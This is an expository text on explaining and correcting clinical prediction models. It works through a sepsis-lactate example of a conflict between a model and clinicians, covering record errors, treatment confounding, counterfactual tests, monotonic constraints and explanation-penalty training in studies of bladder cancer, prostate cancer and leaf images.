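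Another option is to hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians choosing treatments for respiratory failure. Where the model's predictions were mostly wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time alone and 50% when they saw the predictions. Replacing these predictions with a message that the model deferred to the clinician recovered part of the loss. But clinicians then failed to give a needed treatment more often than they did without AI. The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, which a hospital could not do.

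Doctors may also see too few explanations to notice a pattern, a weakness that group-level summaries address. If a shortcut shows up in 5% of heat maps, a doctor who sees six has a 26% chance of seeing it at least once, and could easily dismiss one odd map as noise. An auditor with 1,000 maps would have about 50 examples. SpRAy, a method described in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), clusters large numbers of heat maps to reveal the different strategies a model has learned. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) presents a process in which developers and medical specialists review unusual images and concepts together. For models that use patient records, *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends comparing the most important features in correct and incorrect predictions.

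Such audits have repeatedly found hidden faults in otherwise accurate models, but we can't tell from these successes how many faults the audits missed. The dermatologists who audited five skin cancer classifiers also had hundreds of image pairs to compare and weren't treating patients at the same time. Specialists still have to decide whether a pattern is a fault, and they can misjudge a cluster of 50 maps for the same reasons they can misjudge a single map.

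## How do investigators find out what caused a conflict?

To decide whether an odd pattern is a fault, specialists need to know what produced it. Comparing an explanation with the features they expected does not reveal the cause. Brankovic, Huang and colleagues made this comparison in *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed Using EMR*, using records from two hospitals in Queensland, Australia. One task was to predict which children would return to hospital within 30 days. Senior health administrators had named five useful predictors: earlier hospital stays, earlier emergency visits, age, socioeconomic status and whether the child had stayed longer than a day.

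The researchers trained three models and ranked each model's features by a different method. They used coefficients for a regression, SHAP for a set of decision trees, and, for a neural network, a method that passes the output back through the layers to the inputs. All three rankings put earlier hospital stays first. The regression's top five included none of the administrators' other predictors, which surprised the researchers because doctors trust regression most. They count at least three of the administrators' predictors in each of the other rankings, although reaching three for SHAP seems to require accepting two loosely related features as versions of "longer than a day".

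Brankovic and colleagues list several possible causes of such disagreements. The data may lack important information or contain errors, and related features can stand in for each other, so different models pick different ones. Training also rewards only accurate prediction, and SHAP can mislead when features are correlated. The researchers did not establish which cause produced which disagreement. Since each model had its own explanation method, they could not separate the effect of the model from the effect of the method. To find the cause, an investigator has to change one thing at a time, and it makes sense to start with the checks that take the least effort.

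### What the experts believe, and why

Suppose a hospital trains a model on 10,000 patients with sepsis to predict who will die within 28 days. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen, and doctors treat a high level as a warning sign. But for most patients with lactate above 4 millimoles per litre, SHAP gives lactate a negative score, meaning that it lowered the model's predicted risk of death. The raw records show the same pattern. Of the 2,000 patients with high lactate, 240 died (12%), compared with 1,200 of the other 8,000 (15%).

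The investigator begins by writing down exactly what the doctors believe. They may mean that patients with high lactate die more often than others, that they die more often than patients who are otherwise alike, or that they would die more often if nobody treated them. If lactate is a suppressor variable, it can have a negative weight in a good model even though patients with high lactate die more often than others. But in this case patients with high lactate also died less often in the raw data, so correcting for another feature cannot fully explain the conflict.

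The evidence for the belief matters as much as its wording. *Machine Learning–Augmented Traditional Analysis of Lactate vs Lactate-to-Albumin Ratio* found that deaths from sepsis rose most steeply at lactate levels between 0 and 5 millimoles per litre. Above 5 the curve flattened and became less certain, so a reversal at 3 would be a more serious conflict than one at 9. *Interpretable machine learning-based prediction of 28-day mortality in ICU patients with sepsis* lists lactate among its model's top three predictors. Both studies describe patients under treatment, so they support the first statement better than the third.

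Stating a result precisely can remove a conflict. *Personalized sepsis mortality prediction* reports that patients with an abdominal infection were unexpectedly less likely to die, and suggests that this is because other infections were deadlier. Everyone with sepsis has an infection somewhere, so the result compares patients with abdominal infections to patients with infections elsewhere. It does not contradict a doctor who believes that an abdominal infection is worse than none.

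### Errors in the records

Suppose one ward's analyser reports lactate in milligrams per decilitre. A normal level of 1 millimole per litre is about 9 on that scale, so healthy patients appear dangerously ill in the database. If 800 of the 2,000 high values come from this ward, and 24 of those patients died, then 216 of the other 1,200 died, or 18%. Moving the 800 to the lower group brings that group's death rate to 13.9%. High lactate is again associated with a higher death rate, so the investigation ends, and the hospital converts the units and retrains the model.

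Errors like this can go unnoticed for years. In the pneumonia records behind the asthma example, all normal heart rates were recorded as zero. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) shows that a GAM trained on these records estimated the risk for normal heart rates from the dangerously slow and fast rates on either side. It added 0.22 to the risk score of anyone with a normal heart rate, and gave its lowest score, −0.04, to a heart rate of zero. Test patients had the same zeros, so the model's accuracy didn't reveal the error, which would start to cause harm when a hospital entered patients' true heart rates.

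Chen and colleagues also propose a way to check whether values are missing by chance. The researcher gives missing values a code of their own and fits a GAM. If values are missing purely by chance, the score θ for that code should be close to the curve's average of zero, and

$$z=\frac{\hat\theta}{SE(\hat\theta)}$$

shows how far it is from zero relative to its standard error. Medical tests would often fail this check, because doctors order them for a reason. According to *Biases in electronic health record data* (2018), merely having a test ordered was associated with survival for 233 of 272 laboratory tests. For 118 of 174 tests, the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did. A model's lactate score may therefore partly reflect how worried a doctor was.

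The investigator also needs to know when the hospital took each measurement. If the database keeps the highest lactate of the whole stay, patients who live longer have more blood tests and so more chances of a high reading, while someone who dies within hours may have only one test. A high lactate would then partly be a sign of having survived. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a similar bias, in which patients who survive longer contribute more test results.

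In the rest of the example, the units are correct, few values are missing, and every lactate level comes from a sample taken before treatment. These checks rule out the most common faults in the records, but the reversal remains.

### Testing an explanation as a prediction

Investigators next check whether the explanation itself is wrong. Schirris and colleagues, who studied the bowel cancer model, define an explanation as a hypothesis in ordinary language that predicts the model's output for the cases it covers. They say it should be testable and should not depend on who proposed it, and that changing its details should spoil its predictions. Their example is a classifier that seems to tell cows from camels but actually tells meadows from deserts. Testing it on a picture of a cow in a desert would show which explanation is right.

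Their results show how hard it is to confirm the details. In their test with GPT-4o, an irrelevant explanation about cows and camels gave an AUC of 0.55, and the short explanation based on tumour cells and lymphocytes gave 0.62. But a much more detailed explanation of the cancer model also gave only 0.62.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that claims about a model's internal workings should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They imagine a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. A unit that responds to male doctors could represent either the profession or the sex, and no example from that text can show which. To find out, a researcher has to test the model on a sentence about a man who is not a doctor.

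If the explanation of the sepsis model is correct, raising a patient's lactate should lower the predicted risk. To test this, the investigator takes the records of 1,000 new patients, changes lactate from 2 to 6 and leaves everything else the same. If the predicted risk usually rises, the explanation is unfaithful and the doctors have been objecting to something the model does not do. If the risk instead falls for, say, 870 of the 1,000, the model does treat high lactate as a good sign.

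Some of these altered records may describe impossible patients, with high lactate but none of the changes in blood chemistry that accompany it. *UNMASK* (2026), which studies text classifiers, avoids this problem by starting with real cases in which a suspicious cue is present but the correct label contradicts it. A model that relies on the cue will still often predict the label that usually goes with it. In the sepsis data, the equivalent cases are the 240 patients who had high lactate and died. If the model rated 96 of them as low-risk (40%), compared with 300 of the other 1,200 who died (25%), the difference would be too large to attribute to chance. The two groups might differ in other ways, so this check works best alongside the altered records.

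Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, using records of 435 patients from a British trial in early bladder cancer. The cancer returned in 153 of them. Guidelines treat higher values of seven features, such as tumour stage, as worse. The researchers changed one of these features at a time to the next-worse value and checked whether the model's predicted risk fell. It fell in 74.3% of tests for tumour stage and 90.2% for carcinoma in situ, a flat but aggressive form of the disease.

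The SHAP scores did show this reversal, although Abbas and colleagues say that SHAP missed it. In their own results, the correlation between a patient's tumour stage and its SHAP score was −0.85. But neither stage nor carcinoma in situ was among the ten features on the usual summary chart, so a doctor reading the chart would have seen nothing wrong.

### Refitting on other samples and with other models

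A reversal can be an accident of one training run, so the investigator retrains the model on different samples of patients and tries other types of model. If only some of the equally accurate models reverse lactate's effect on the prediction, the data do not show which direction is correct, and the hospital has no reason to believe the version it happened to train. Li shows that an explanation can fit the original data well but be wrong, and that a population with more patients of a kind that was rare in those data can expose the error.

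Suppose lactate comes out as protective in 48 of 50 new samples, and logistic regression and a neural network both show the same association. This rules out a quirk of one model but doesn't explain why the pattern is in the data.

The bladder cancer study found the same thing. Logistic regression gave carcinoma in situ a negative weight in all 50 training samples and stage a negative weight in 41 of them. This matches the patient records, in which the cancer returned in 45.1% of patients whose tumours were at the lowest stage and 28.4% of those at the next stage.

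In the records, more tumours did mean more recurrences, but the model still reversed this relationship in 19.7% of tests. Abbas and colleagues call this the decisive result because the model cannot have copied the error from the data. However, the reversal may be noise. By their own calculation, a model with 18 features needs 1,454 patients, and they had 435, so the model's two reversals may have different causes.

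### Comparing treated and untreated patients

Treatment confounding is now the main suspect in the sepsis example. Suppose the hospital sends most patients with lactate above 4 straight to intensive care:

| Deaths | High lactate | Lower lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate intensive care | 128 of 1,600 (8%) | 48 of 800 (6%) |
| No immediate intensive care | 112 of 400 (28%) | 1,152 of 7,200 (16%) |
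| All patients | 240 of 2,000 (12%) | 1,200 of 8,000 (15%) |

Patients with high lactate die more often than other patients, whether or not they go straight to intensive care. They die less often overall because 80% of them go there, compared with 10% of the rest. If they had died less often in both of the first two rows, this difference in care could not explain the reversal.

The comparison is still imperfect because doctors chose whom to treat. The 400 patients with high lactate who stayed out of intensive care may include people too frail to benefit from it. It is fairer to compare patients just below and just above the threshold of 4, since a patient at 3.9 is about as ill as one at 4.1. Suppose 20% of the 400 patients just below 4 went straight to intensive care and 17% died, while 80% of the 400 just above it went and 11% died. Treatment rose by 60 percentage points and deaths fell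 by 6. If nothing else changes at 4, intensive care prevented about 6/60, or 10 deaths for every 100 extra patients treated.

The investigation can also end with the conclusion that the model describes the records correctly but that the hospital should not use it to decide which patients do not need intensive care.

Abbas and colleagues could not make this comparison because their trial had no measure of treatment that was separate enough from disease severity. They think treatment is the more likely cause. They consider selection bias ruled out because the reversal remained when they put back 37 patients they had excluded for short follow-up, but this check rules out only bias from that exclusion. The trial admitted only patients at intermediate or high risk, so someone with a tumour at the lowest stage probably needed another risk factor to qualify, and that factor could have made the cancer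 more likely to return.

The guidelines' expectation may also be partly wrong. Abbas and colleagues cite evidence about patients on long-term BCG, a treatment that stimulates the immune system in the bladder. In these patients, stage and grade predict whether the cancer progresses or kills, while the number of tumours and earlier recurrences predict whether it comes back. Treatment, selection and an imprecise expectation all remain possible causes of the conflict.

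### Other hospitals and new trials

External data can distinguish some of these causes if the investigator chooses the hospital carefully. Suppose a second hospital has no rule about lactate and sends few patients with high lactate straight to intensive care. The model predicts 60 deaths among the hospital's 500 patients with high lactate, but 120 die. The investigator would expect such an excess if treatment confounding caused the conflict. A hospital with the same rule would probably have had close to 60 deaths, which would have shown very little. Similarly, an external test doesn't expose a shortcut that both hospitals share.

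Abbas and colleagues tested their model on groups of hospitals left out of training. Its AUC was 0.721, the same as that of a corrected version without the reversals. All the hospitals belonged to one trial and probably treated patients in similar ways, so this test could not show which version would do better elsewhere.

Suppose instead that in the sepsis example, patients with high lactate die less often than other patients whether or not they get immediate intensive care, and that the same is true at the second hospital. The investigator would then need to examine the doctors' belief, and might find that 1,400 of the 2,000 patients with high lactate take a drug that raises lactate without depriving tissues of oxygen. Of these, 84 died (6%), compared with 156 of the other 600 (26%). High lactate would still be a warning sign for most people, but not for those who take the drug.

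Anyone who searches through enough subgroups will find one that fits, so this idea needs to be tested on new patients. A trial could randomly assign 2,000 patients who take the drug and have high lactate either to immediate intensive care or to close observation on a ward. This would have been unethical at the outset, because doctors had good reason to think all such patients were in danger. If 50 of 1,000 die in one group and 52 of 1,000 in the other, immediate intensive care probably does little for them, although the trial could miss a difference of about two percentage points. The doctors would then add an exception to their rule, and the developers would add the drug to the model's features.

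### Forcing a model to respond in the expected direction

The right correction depends on the cause. Wrong units should be fixed in the database. Missing values are harder to fix because often nobody can go back and measure them. Chen and colleagues instead edited the heart rate curve, giving every rate from 38 to 125 about the same low score as a rate of zero. They had to assume that patients' true heart rates were spread evenly across that range.

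Most models have no separate curve to edit. Developers can instead train them with a monotonic constraint, which prevents the predicted risk *f* from falling when one feature rises and the others stay the same:

$$f(x_j',\,x_{-j})\ \ge\ f(x_j,\,x_{-j})\quad\text{whenever } x_j'\ge x_j$$

Here *x*ⱼ is the constrained feature and *x*₋ⱼ is all the others. A model made of decision trees repeatedly splits patients into two groups, one with higher values of a feature and one with lower values. Under the constraint, the training program rejects any split that would give the higher-value group a lower risk, and it stops later splits from reversing that order.

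Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, used records of 85,432 American men treated for prostate cancer to build a model that predicted from 23 features who would be alive ten years after treatment. Without constraints, the model's predicted survival sometimes rose as the cancer stage or another warning sign got worse, even after training on 68,345 patients. The researchers asked five clinicians whether each feature should raise or lower survival. They used the answers and further discussion with one clinical colleague to choose nine features that should only lower survival, including age, tumour stage and blood level of prostate-specific antigen.

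The AUC was 0.77 with or without the constraints. With only 100 or 200 training patients, the constrained model did better, because the clinicians' knowledge partly made up for the small amount of data. Vallon and colleagues also constrained the same nine features in the opposite direction, and performance fell at every sample size they tried. The records therefore mostly agreed with the clinicians, and the original constraints probably smoothed out small bumps in the curves instead of suppressing a strong pattern. The researchers did not establish what caused the bumps.

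They then asked whether clinicians could tell the two models apart. Six clinicians reviewed 36 patients each. For every patient, they saw two charts of SHAP scores, one from each model, and chose the better prediction without knowing how the models differed. They picked the constrained model 47.7% of the time, no better than chance. They were more likely to pick it when the two sets of scores differed more, with the odds rising by about a third for each unit of difference. The paper presents this as a first sign that clinicians' preferences could help train such models. The result is modest, but the task was hard because each chart showed only five features for a single patient, and a curve that bends the wrong way is visible only across many patients.

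Constraints work differently when the data contradict the experts. If the data slope downwards and the constraint forbids a downward slope, the best remaining fit is often flat. In the bladder cancer study, the constraints removed every reversal and barely changed the AUC, which went from 0.718 to 0.723. But tumour stage fell to 17th in importance out of 18 features, and carcinoma in situ fell to last. Abbas and colleagues accept that the constraint suppresses the effects of these features instead of correcting their direction, and consider a model with no stage effect safer than one with a reversed effect. A urologist could still object to a model in which tumour stage has no effect.

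With a constraint on lactate, the model would predict a risk of about 14.4% for an average sepsis patient at any lactate level. Without immediate intensive care, the death rates were 28% and 16%. Like setting the asthma term to zero, the constraint would remove the false reassurance but leave the real danger out of the predictions. The developers would have to estimate that danger from untreated patients or from other studies.

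### Penalising reliance on the wrong features

A constraint on direction is no use when a feature should not matter at all. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

$$L=-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}+\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\right)^2+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

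The first term measures how badly the predictions *ŷ* fit the labels *y*, over all cases *n* and classes *k*. For the second term, an expert sets *A* to 1 for each feature *d* that should be irrelevant in case *n*, and to 0 otherwise. The term grows when the output is sensitive to a feature the expert marked. The third term keeps the network's weights θ small, and the λs set how much the second and third terms count.

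They tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 55% of the test images right, compared with 96% for the same network on digits without squares. Training with the penalty, with the squares marked as irrelevant, restored the lost accuracy.

The method can also help when nobody knows which features are wrong. Ross and colleagues trained a network, then trained another with a penalty for relying on the features the first had relied on most. They repeated this to produce a series of models for an expert to inspect. On the digits, the second network ignored the squares well enough to regain normal accuracy, although some later networks used them again.

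In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues applied a similar penalty to a real problem. Their network identified diseased sugar beet leaves with 99% accuracy from images that record many wavelengths of light. GradCAM maps showed that for infected leaves it relied on the agar, the gel under the samples. A plant biologist marked the leaf tissue as the only relevant area, and the researchers retrained the network with a penalty for relying on anything else. Its accuracy fell to 95%, but its maps now highlighted the disease spots.

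The corrected network probably lost four points because it could no longer use the shortcut. The researchers had no images without the shortcut, so they replaced the background in the test images with average colours. On these images, the corrected network was 87% accurate and the original 81%. With a different choice of colours, the figures were 82% and 50%. With ordinary colour images, the researchers could not stop the network from using the background. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes that the explanations are faithful and that the expert is right.

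### What forced agreement can hide or erase

If the explanations are unfaithful, training may improve the picture more than the model. Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, examined this possibility with the same kind of digits. They measured how much of the grey square each explanation method highlighted, before and after training with a penalty on the gradient:

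| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 23.1% | 0% |
| GradCAM | 38.7% | 13.3% |
| LIME | 59.8% | 32.1% |

Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the network still relied on the squares, but their accuracy figures suggest that it did not. On test images with random squares, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 98.8%, the same as for a network trained without any squares, so the remaining highlights may be errors by GradCAM and LIME. A clean gradient map is poor evidence that the network ignores the squares, because training rewarded the network for producing one. Accuracy on random squares is much better evidence, but measuring it requires test images in which the shortcut no longer works.

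A model can also replace one bad feature with another. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) shows mathematically, for a simple linear model, that removing one spurious feature can increase the weight on a second one related to it. Something similar may have happened in the bladder cancer model. After the constraints stopped it from using stage and carcinoma in situ, the model kept its accuracy by using the eleven unconstrained features. If treatment distorted the records, some of those features may be distorted in the same way, and a test that covers only the seven constrained features would not reveal it.

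The opposite danger is that a correction removes something true. In the harmless-drug version of the example, if the sepsis team had constrained lactate as soon as the doctors objected, the model would have stopped treating high lactate as a good sign, and nobody would have had a reason to ask which drugs the patients were taking. The doctors would have seen an explanation they agreed with and kept sending those patients to intensive care.

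Forcing nine features the wrong way made the prostate cancer model less accurate, but a constraint that is wrong only for a small group of patients might change the AUC too little for anyone to notice. A team can guard against this by keeping the unconstrained model and following up the patients for whom the two versions disagree most. Those patients' outcomes, along with records of their treatment, would be better evidence than which explanation clinicians prefer.
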